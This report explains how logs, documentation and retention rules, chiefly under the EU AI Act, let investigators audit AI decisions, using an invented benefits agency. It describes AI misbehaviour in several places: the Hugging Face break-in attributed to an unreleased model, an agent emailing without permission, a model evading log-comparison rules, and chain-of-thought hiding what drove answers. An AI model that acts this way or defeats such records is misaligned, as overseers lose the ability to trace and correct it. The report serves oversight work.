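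Human review can slow an agent's work considerably. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and that its agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25% more code changes, but the most active programmers may be more likely to turn it on.

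After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its model training for two weeks and used the time partly to extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI says its wider response, which also kept its largest planned training run on hold, came at "significant cost and delays" to its research.

If properly checking a refusal takes twelve minutes, the benefits agency's five caseworkers can check 175 a day, half the refusals the system produces. The other 175 claimants would have to wait, and the backlog would reach 3,500 people after 20 working days. Some of them would be entitled to the money and have nothing to live on in the meantime. The agency can't reduce the number of people who claim, so slowing the system works only as a temporary measure, for example while the agency investigates a faulty update.

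Giving the system a narrower role could work for longer. The agency could let it recommend refusals only for simple reasons that a caseworker can check quickly, such as savings above the legal limit, and have staff decide the other doubtful claims themselves. The agency would need more staff for those claims and would lose some of the cost savings it bought the system for.

A short delay before decisions take effect would cost less. The system sends about 470 payments and requests for evidence every two hours without anyone checking them individually. If the agency held them until the next morning, the supervisor could cancel a faulty batch before any money left, and claimants would wait one more day.

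## What must be recorded, and for how long?

Caseworkers and automated monitors will miss some wrongful refusals. When a claimant later disputes one, the tribunal depends on what the law required the supplier and the agency to record, and on how long they had to keep it. In the European Union (EU), these duties come mainly from the AI Act, which places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits among the high-risk uses, so the benefits system would count.

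### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July because the technical standards and national authorities that suppliers needed weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the rules to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and, from 2 August 2028, to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

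Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses dated 20 November, gives the same dates. It points out that these dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't count on a further extension.

If the supplier first sold a system's type and model in the EU before the start date, the Act applies to that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the supplier had sold the benefits system to another agency in 2027, this agency could start using the same design in January 2028 without these duties. The example below assumes that the supplier first sells the system in January 2028.

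### Documentation for ten years, logs for six months

| Articles | Who must act | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Supplier | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 12 and 19 | Supplier | Automatic logs under its control | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26 | Agency | Automatic logs under its control | The same |
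| 72 | Supplier | A plan for monitoring the system in use, and the data it collects | Ten years for the plan; Article 72 sets no period for the data |

Article 11 requires the supplier to write the technical documentation before releasing the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and include, among other things, where the training data came from. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger ones.

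*Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the supplier to keep its quality management records and its formal declaration that the AI system complies. If the supplier goes bankrupt within the ten years, the documents must stay available under conditions set by each member state.

The supplier keeps all this for the authorities, so a claimant can't simply ask to see it. Article 18 also doesn't cover the agency's own records about the system, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the purchase or the calculation that gave caseworkers six minutes a claim. Those survive only if another rule requires the agency to keep them or it does so out of habit.

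Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets how long the supplier must keep the logs, and Article 26 (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) sets the same minimum for the agency. Each party must keep only the logs it controls. The supplier's servers might record the model's version and the documents it received, while the agency's software records which caseworker confirmed the refusal. An investigator would need both logs, and either party could delete its own first.

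Under Article 72, the supplier must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which the supplier must keep for ten years. The Omnibus dropped the proposed compulsory template for this plan, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Article 72 itself was not postponed, but it binds only suppliers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates.

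### A refusal in January 2028

Suppose the benefits system enters service in January 2028 and refuses a claim that month. The supplier and the agency keep only the minimum.

| Date | What happens | Log of the refusal | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The system recommends refusal and a caseworker confirms it | Exists | Exists |
| July 2028 | Six months have passed | Supplier and agency may delete it | Exists |
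| 2029 | The claimant complains | Gone | Exists |
| January 2038 | Ten years have passed | Gone | Supplier may delete it |

The official who handles the complaint in 2029 can learn what the system was meant to do, how the supplier tested it, and which weaknesses the supplier knew about. But she can't find out which version handled this claim, whether the model received the claimant's payslip, or what it recommended. The agency's ordinary case file may still contain the claim and the refusal letter, but the letter may not give the real reasons.

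Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. Disputes over a system that refuses income support can last for years, so there is a good argument that six months is too short for such a system under the Act itself. No court has ruled on this, since the duty hasn't started. Other laws may require longer retention. Banks, for example, have to keep these logs with the records they hold under financial services law. The Act also allows other laws to shorten the period, and specifically mentions data protection law, which could require earlier deletion.

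The ten-year period starts when the system is released, not when the agency stops using it. If the agency still used the system in June 2037, the documentation behind a refusal that month could disappear seven months later. A major modification might restart the period, since the Act treats a substantially modified system as new, but a series of small updates might not.

Enforcement can also take much longer than six months. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority, with some exceptions, over suppliers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If the benefits supplier is one of them, the AI Office can penalise an infringement for up to five years after it happens. An infringement in January 2028 could therefore lead to a fine in late 2032, more than four years after the supplier was free to delete the logs. The AI Office can order a company to retain any data it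 considers necessary, but this helps only if the data still exist.

### Which events to log

The Act specifies little about what a log must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the supplier monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

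A similar list would suit the benefits system, but the law doesn't provide one. If the supplier logged only that a claim went to the refusal queue at 10:42, an investigator couldn't tell which documents the model had processed or who had checked its recommendation, even if both parties kept the log for ten years.

The supplier would struggle to defend a log with so little in it. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the supplier didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Someone reading a log without version numbers probably couldn't identify such a change. The case for recording every document the model received is weaker, because a supplier could argue that summary statistics are enough to monitor the system.

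### The two logging standards

Standards bodies are preparing two documents that would make the duty more specific. Suppliers don't have to follow them, but if the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that suppliers who follow it meet the corresponding legal requirement.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European draft had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but the European version of that standard still as a final draft. The European standards committee, CEN, has scheduled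 prEN 18229-1 for publication on 30 May 2027, which would give suppliers only six months to apply it before the Annex III rules start.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the events that should trigger a log entry into three categories. The first is ordinary operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. The second is automated monitoring, which may detect bias or a gradual change in the model's performance. The third is human oversight, which includes manual interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what entries should contain, including time stamps, error messages, the component involved and, where privacy permits, the user's identity.

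In the benefits case, the log might record a blurred photograph of a payslip as an unusual input, and it would record a caseworker's rejection of a recommendation as an intervention. However, the system may misread a payslip without flagging it as unusual, and the caseworker would not notice the error. Only a routine entry for every request and its outcome would then preserve evidence of the mistake.

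The same draft says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what is important may change later. That is an argument for logging generously at first, although the draft also notes that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of prEN 18229-1, can require suppliers to keep logs beyond the six-month minimum. The supplier must identify situations in which its system could cause harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. If any of that harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The agency can reverse a wrongful refusal by paying the arrears, but it can't necessarily give back a home that the claimant lost in the meantime. The supplier would therefore find it hard to justify deleting the log after six months.

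The rule could still change before the standard is final. The draft also defines traceability mainly from a regulator's point of view. The logs should let an authority or the supplier verify that the system running was the version on the market and that it ran within its intended purpose, but a system that passes this check can still wrongly refuse someone.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

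All these duties depend on a product reaching users. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers suppliers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or who put AI systems into service there. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The Act's definition of these models excludes any that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

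The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, as well as those it sells. A company that builds a tool to rank its own job applicants in the EU has to comply even if it never sells the tool. The Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company is still testing in its laboratory.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model it had never released mainly caused the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena. These demands came after the incident, so they could protect only the records that OpenAI had chosen to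 make and still held. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

The exemption is narrower for models that a company later releases, because their documentation must describe how the company trained and tested them. The company does not have to produce this documentation for models it abandons or keeps for itself. The exemption is reasonable because researchers try many prototypes and most never affect anyone, but that justification is weak for agents that can reach the internet during a test.

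### General-purpose models in Europe and America

Developers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation in the EU since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500 notes. Article 53, which contains the basic duty, sets no retention period. Developers based outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, who must keep the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

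California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. This rule preserves much less than the EU's documentation duty, because it covers only information that belongs in the published documents.

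New York's legislature passed a broader rule in its RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required developers to keep their safety protocols and detailed test records while a model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Starting the five years at the end of deployment avoids the EU's problem with systems that stay in use for a long time. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text is not a reliable guide to what developers must now keep.

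None of these rules requires developers to log individual answers. If the benefits supplier built its system on another company's model, that company's documentation would describe the model but not how it processed a particular claim. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply, but doesn't specify how long either must keep that information.

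California's employment regulations come closer to requiring the decision logs a claimant would need. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the inputs and result of a decision. A rejected job applicant in California could therefore still have evidence three years after the EU's minimum period would have ended.

### How much is too much?

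Limited storage is no longer a strong reason to delete logs early. If the documents for each claim take up two megabytes, the agency's half a million annual claims fill one terabyte a year, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Privacy is a better reason. The benefits log would contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, and the longer it is kept, the more chances there are for someone to steal it or use it for something else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep data about identifiable people only as long as they need it for their purpose. It sets no fixed time limit, and people's right to have their data deleted doesn't cover data that an organisation needs for legal claims. That exception makes it easier to keep the log of a disputed refusal, but it is harder to apply to every benefits claim that somebody might one day dispute.

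These interests conflicted sharply in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company in 2023 for using its articles without permission. OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. The Times argued that this could destroy evidence, for example if people who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete their conversations.

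In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but a higher judge upheld the order in June. The order didn't cover some business customers, including those whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September, although OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

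The plaintiffs had a legitimate concern, since nobody can recover deleted evidence if a court later decides it was relevant. But the order preserved a huge number of people's private conversations to find the much smaller number that mattered. It also shows that an organisation can't promise that it alone will decide what happens to its logs. The benefits agency should assume that a court may one day want whatever it keeps.

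The agency can reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. Suppose national law lets claimants challenge a refusal for three years. In that time the system refuses about 260,000 claims and sends another 1.2 million to the other two queues. If the agency kept the logs of refusals for three years and deleted the rest after six months, it would still have the evidence for almost every appeal. It could replace claimants' names with codes and store the key separately. When a claimant complained, it would stop deleting records of her claim until the dispute ended.

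This arrangement would make discrimination harder to prove, because an investigator has to compare refused claims with paid ones. A random sample of the other claims, with identifying details removed, would be enough for many comparisons. Sampling one in twenty would add about 62,000 claims over the three years. But the sample wouldn't help a claimant whom the agency later accuses of being overpaid, since she needs the log of her own payment. The agency should therefore keep at least a short entry for each payment for as long as it can demand the money back. The entry should include the model version, the recommendation and the documents the model used.

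## What makes a log good enough to settle a claim?

An agency can keep a log for years and still be unable to settle a dispute with it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events, but it doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a claim about a system. If the benefits agency tells a tribunal that a caseworker confirms every refusal, the tribunal needs to know what would prove that claim.

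Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar statement by an invented firm: "a person approves every external email". The firm's AI agent reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and sends them by email.

### Four things to fix in advance

An auditor can't check the firm's statement because it doesn't specify which months it covers or whether approving ten documents at once counts. Zhao requires the firm to settle four things before anyone looks at the evidence.

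| What to fix | What the firm specifies |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment |
| Scope | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, a log of permissions from a separate authorisation server, and a delivery log from the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through |
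| Decision rule | The evidence needed for each possible verdict |

The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it is still true if a person approves several documents for one recipient in a single step. A client who had heard only the original statement might have expected more.

The method comes from accounting, where auditors check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails this check. Agreeing beforehand on what counts also makes it harder for the firm to dismiss an awkward email later.

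An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The evidence supports the claim if it shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each email complied with the policy. It contradicts the claim if it proves a single violation. If the alleged violation is a missing permission, proving it requires a complete permission log for that period, since otherwise the permission might have been granted and its record lost. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

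A claim about every case is much easier to contradict than to support. The benefits system recommends about 7,000 refusals in 20 working days. To support a claim that caseworkers confirmed every refusal in that period, the agency would have to match each refusal letter to a confirmation, while a claimant could disprove it with one letter that nobody confirmed.

### Four emails in March

At first the firm's auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. It shows what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so the auditor can't settle the claim yet.

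The auditor then obtains the logs. On 4 March the agent sent an attachment to an outside address. The authorisation server had recorded a person's approval three seconds earlier, and the gateway recorded the delivery one second later. All the records agree on the recipient and the attachment, so this email complied with the policy.

On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under a user's account, but no permission. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching permission either. This email alone contradicts the claim about March.

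For another email, the agent's log records no permission and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A permission may have existed, so the auditor can't conclude that sending the email was a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The agent's log passes every test for tampering, but it omits the last of the four emails with attachments that the gateway recorded from the agent's account. The agent may have sent that email outside its usual software, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out who sent it.

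Zhao constructed this case for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real system. The case is still useful for showing how often the verdict depends on a record the agent didn't write.

### A click or a permission

The chat confirmation of 6 March is weak evidence because the agent's own software wrote it. A fault in that software could record "confirmed" when nobody had clicked. Even if someone did click, the entry may not show which recipient and attachment they saw.

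The authorisation server is separate from the agent, which can't write to the server's log. Each permission includes the recipient and a hash of the attachment, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. If the agent swapped the attachment after the approval, the codes would no longer match. Zhao quotes a draft internet standard on AI agent identity, which likewise states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

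The server also has to track how many times the agent uses each permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which an agent that retried a task or resumed after a crash could act several times on one approval. Counting the uses on the server prevented this.

The benefits agency could apply the same idea by having its printing system reject any refusal letter unless a separate server held a caseworker's approval for that claim and the letter's exact text. This arrangement would be much less convincing if one administrator could change both systems. Zhao assumes that the team running the agent can't alter the other team's records, and an auditor would have to verify this.

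A click or a permission doesn't show what the person understood. A caseworker who approved 70 refusals without reading them would still leave perfect records.

### How a hash chain works

Many logs use a hash chain to make later changes visible. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and nobody can in practice find a second text with the same code. For each new entry, the software combines the entry with the previous code and computes a new one:

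h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Each code therefore depends on all the entries before it. Suppose the benefits log contains three refusals, and someone later changes the second to make it look as if a caseworker had confirmed it. The codes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Text after the change | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 811 refused, confirmed | 7c | Claim 811 refused, confirmed | 7c |
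| 2 | Claim 812 refused, not confirmed | e4 | Claim 812 refused, confirmed | 50 |
| 3 | Claim 813 refused, confirmed | 19 | Claim 813 refused, confirmed | b8 |

If the person changes only the text of entry 2, the entry no longer matches its code, e4. But someone with full access to the log can also recompute the codes for entries 2 and 3, and the chain will look valid again.

To prevent this, an outside party has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest code. If the agency sent the code 19 to the national audit office that evening, the office could later see that the altered log ends in b8 instead of 19. The checkpoint would also expose a deleted entry, even the last one, whose removal would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The audit office wouldn't need to see any claims until there was a dispute. Someone could still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint.

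A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the log omits claim 812 from the start, the entry for claim 813 follows the one for claim 811, and every code is correct, including the one the audit office holds. The chain can show that nobody has altered the recorded entries (integrity), but not that the log contains every relevant event (completeness).

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent's log by changing the agent's harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

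They also found entries missing from the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness they hadn't modified. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This problem or one other left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked complete. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

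A crash can erase entries too, because software often acts first and holds the log entry in temporary memory for a moment before saving it to disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much logging slows when software waits until each entry is safely on disk. On one computer, the median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and capacity fell from about 27,000 entries a second to about 240. For the benefits agency's 2,000 daily claims, this would add a total of about 32 seconds of waiting a day.

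Beshane's software also returns a signed receipt for each entry. If the agency printed the receipt on each refusal letter, a claimant could later demand the matching entry, and the agency would have trouble denying that the entry existed. But without an outside witness, the agency could still restore an older copy of the log or show different versions to different people.

### Comparing two records

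To find a missing event, an auditor needs a second record from a source that whoever keeps the first record doesn't control. The auditor then checks each record against the other. If the printing system recorded 350 refusal letters in a day and the approval server has 347 approvals, at least three letters have no matching approval. An approval without a letter would also need explaining.

Dai and colleagues built a second record of coding agents' activity by logging, outside the harness, every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then altered 66 of the harness's logs, and comparing the two records exposed 64 of the changes. The comparison found no invented content in 84 unaltered logs, but it showed that 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, were missing tool calls. The team set the comparison rules before the runs, so they couldn't have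 adjusted them to fit the results.

At first, the rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The researchers then added more exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself, which reduced the number to one. An AI model that knew the rules got 35 false entries past them by repeating genuine sentences, but a small repair stopped every attempt in the next round. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of up to seven minutes.

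Reading a single log carefully works much less well. One AI model flagged 49% of carefully altered logs and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. The AI models were good at identifying the fault in a run, but they overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

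Two records can also agree because both contain the same false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the harness's log received the result, so the record of the model's messages repeated the error. But the record of programs included the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the same reason, the benefits agency would learn more from its bank's record of payments than from a second copy of what the system reported.

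### Cost and recovery

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, offers three kinds of evidence about whether better records are needed and practical. One is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted a model's input without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that systems with such flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the records themselves.

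In one test, a gate that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed, hash-chained record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. The gate stopped all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. False alarms would be a problem at a large scale, since a company whose agents take a million actions a day would get about 12,000 of them.

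Nian and colleagues tested a way to identify which agent wrote a text when logs are missing. Their method slightly adjusts an agent's word choices to leave a hidden statistical pattern. When four to six agents worked together, the method identified the agent behind 82% to 87% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the final text. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it attributed text to the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

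Investigators could use this method to decide which agent to examine first, but on its own it would be poor evidence that a particular agent was at fault. It also works only if someone sets it up before the text is written, and it can't show whether an action complied with a policy.

All three tests used the researchers' own tools. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet combined them in a complete audit of one working system. They also didn't examine commercial agents, whose records may be better or worse.

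### One decision in several logs

Logs become harder to use when several agents contribute to a decision. Suppose the benefits supplier replaces its model with three agents. One reads the claimant's documents, another checks employment records held by a different company, and a third recommends a queue. The document agent misreads a monthly wage of €1,200 as €2,100 and passes on the summary "income above limit". The recommending agent correctly applies the rule to that summary, so its log shows nothing wrong.

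To find the mistake, an investigator needs the document agent's log and an identifier that links the summary to this claim. If the employment records matter too, she needs the other company's log, which may use different identifiers and may no longer exist.

Some violations don't appear in any single agent's log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company where one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal and another is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The company still breaks its rules if information from the documents reaches the traders. A list of the two actions can't show whether this happened, however secure the log is. The records also have to identify the documents as confidential and show which information went into the message.

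*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of system by how many of the six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision their designs produce without extra recording. A system that follows written rules produces five, a mixture of rules and machine learning three, a learned model with human review one, and a group of agents that delegate work to each other none. These are one researcher's ratings of typical designs, not measurements of real systems, and they don't rule out adding the missing records.

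Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes a linked record whenever information moves between agents, or between an agent's memory and its tools. Each record includes where the information came from and which permission applied. In 120 runs with planted faults, tracing these links identified the step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 10.8% and 16.7% for two ordinary kinds of log. When the researchers removed the links between inputs and outputs from their own records, the figure fell to 48.3%.

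The planted faults were the kinds that the records were designed to trace, so the success rate would probably be lower for unexpected faults. An agent that found an unlogged way to pass on information would also leave a gap in the records. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that an agency buying a multi-agent system should require linked records in the contract, because it can't recreate the links after a dispute begins.

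### What happened, and why

A log of an opaque system can include every action and still not settle what happened, let alone why. Janssen's example is whether a person was able to intervene. The benefits log may show that a caseworker confirmed a refusal at 10:42. To establish whether she could have stopped it, an investigator also needs to know what authority she had and how much time the system gave her.

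A good log can explain a lot about why something happened. With linked records, an investigator could show that the system refused a claim because the document agent misread a payslip. A tribunal may not need a deeper explanation to overturn the refusal.

Investigators can also rerun a decision, changing one detail at a time, if the log records the exact documents, instructions and model version and the supplier still has that version. Suppose the system refuses a claim in 90 of 100 reruns with the claimant's real postcode and in 30 of 100 with a different one. That would be much better evidence about her claim than a pattern across a thousand other claims. It still wouldn't prove that the postcode decided the original run, because the system sometimes refuses the claim with the other postcode too.

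Rerunning a decision from its log doesn't show whether the decision was appropriate. Solozobov notes that many logs contain enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the organisation used the right data or a suitable model.

Logs are least able to show why the model itself produced an answer. A log can preserve the model's chain of thought, but that text may leave out whatever drove the answer, as it did when models wrote that a bet had not affected their estimates when it had. A second record of the same text would confirm only that the model wrote it. Rerunning the model may recover its internal calculations, but nobody can yet reliably turn them into reasons.

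Other reasons are missing because people rarely record them in a log. The benefits log might show that on 3 March the agency began sending doubtful claims to the refusal queue instead of asking for more evidence. To learn whether managers did this to save money or by mistake, a tribunal would need the minutes of their meetings or someone who was there and remembers.

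## How do documentation and institutional memory decay?

Minutes can go missing, and the people who attended a meeting may leave or forget what they agreed. This happens in every organisation, but it can do more damage when the lost knowledge concerns an opaque system. If the documents about a readable system disappear, an engineer can recover part of what they contained from the code. Nobody can read an opaque system that way, so the record may be the only source of this knowledge.

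Suppose the benefits agency used a program with written rules and lost every document about it. An engineer could still find the €10,000 limit on savings in the code. With a learned model, testers would have to submit claims with different savings and see where the refusals began. They might find that the model refuses most claims above €10,000 but approves some for reasons no one can identify.

| Lost knowledge | Program with written rules | Learned model |
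|---|---|---|
| How savings affect claims | An engineer can read the rule | Testers can estimate it from many claims |
| Why the system refused one claim | An engineer can trace the claim through the rules | Testers can rerun the claim, but may not find the reason |
| What the officials who approved the system knew about its faults | Not in the code | Not in the weights |
| Why managers chose €10,000 | Not in the code, unless a programmer left a comment | Not in the weights |

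The argument therefore holds for how a system works, but not for what people knew or intended.

### What staff take with them

Organisations also forget how their software works when people can read its code. In Britain's Horizon scandal, courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software that did not use machine learning.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave an early account of the problem in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. One team of programmers took over a compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions) from another. The new team had full documentation and could ask the original programmers for advice. They still proposed changes that ignored features the documentation discussed at length, and the original programmers saw the mistakes immediately. Years later, after others had worked on the compiler without the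 original programmers' help, the many additions had stopped the original design from serving its purpose.

Naur concluded that much of what matters about a program exists only in its programmers' understanding. He relied on only two cases, this compiler and a large system for monitoring industrial production, but they give good reason to doubt that readable code preserves everything its makers knew. The later programmers could still read the compiler's code to see what it did. People who inherit a learned model lose its makers' understanding and also can't learn what the model does by reading its code.

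Normal staff turnover is enough to cause this. Suppose eight people helped approve the benefits system, and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. On average, about four will remain after three years and two or three after five. If only one of them knows why the agency accepted a particular test result, the chance that she will still work there after five years is about one in three. The agency can ask people to write down what they know before they leave, but they can't foresee every question a tribunal will ask.

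### Documents that describe an earlier version

An intact document can still mislead readers if the system or policy it describes has changed since it was written. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how well AI developers explain such changes in their safety frameworks, the documents that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer would do about them.

Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of those revisions, the developer published some account of its changes. Readers couldn't identify 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) from those accounts. That includes changes the developer described only in general terms, for example by saying that some requirements had become less prescriptive. The accounts omitted 30% of the material changes entirely.

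Changes that weakened a commitment were harder to identify than those that strengthened one (70% versus 52%, on the stricter measure). Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu suggests that the people who write these accounts describe the changes they meant to make and overlook others. This would explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they omit weakened commitments more often. Zhu doesn't claim that developers hide changes deliberately.

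A reader with both versions of a document can compare them, but old versions are sometimes hard to find. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, and couldn't obtain three versions known to exist. Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of its compliance framework, so readers could see the list of changes but couldn't check it against those texts.

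Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. The other classifiers were language models, and they often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. The study covers company policies, but documents about individual models may age differently.

Several studies examine the documentation of individual models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses, but the quality of the cards varied widely.

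Documentation also gets shorter as developers adapt one another's models. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined about two million models, an adapted model's model card is on average half as long as the original's. About 30% of adapted models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. A short card may be enough if it links to a good card for the original model, but then readers depend on both staying online.

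Version numbers don't always show how much a model has changed. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that the weight files differed in 48% of minor version changes, such as from 1.1 to 1.2. Developers revised the model card in 80% of minor version changes, but a revised card may not explain how the new weights differ.

### Hosted models that change or disappear

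The supplier runs the benefits agency's model, so the agency never holds a copy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models this way. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. A log that recorded only that name couldn't show which model had handled a claim.

Five of the nine companies document how customers can keep using one fixed model version. Only two publish a list of which version each general model name currently refers to. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to how an existing model behaves. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

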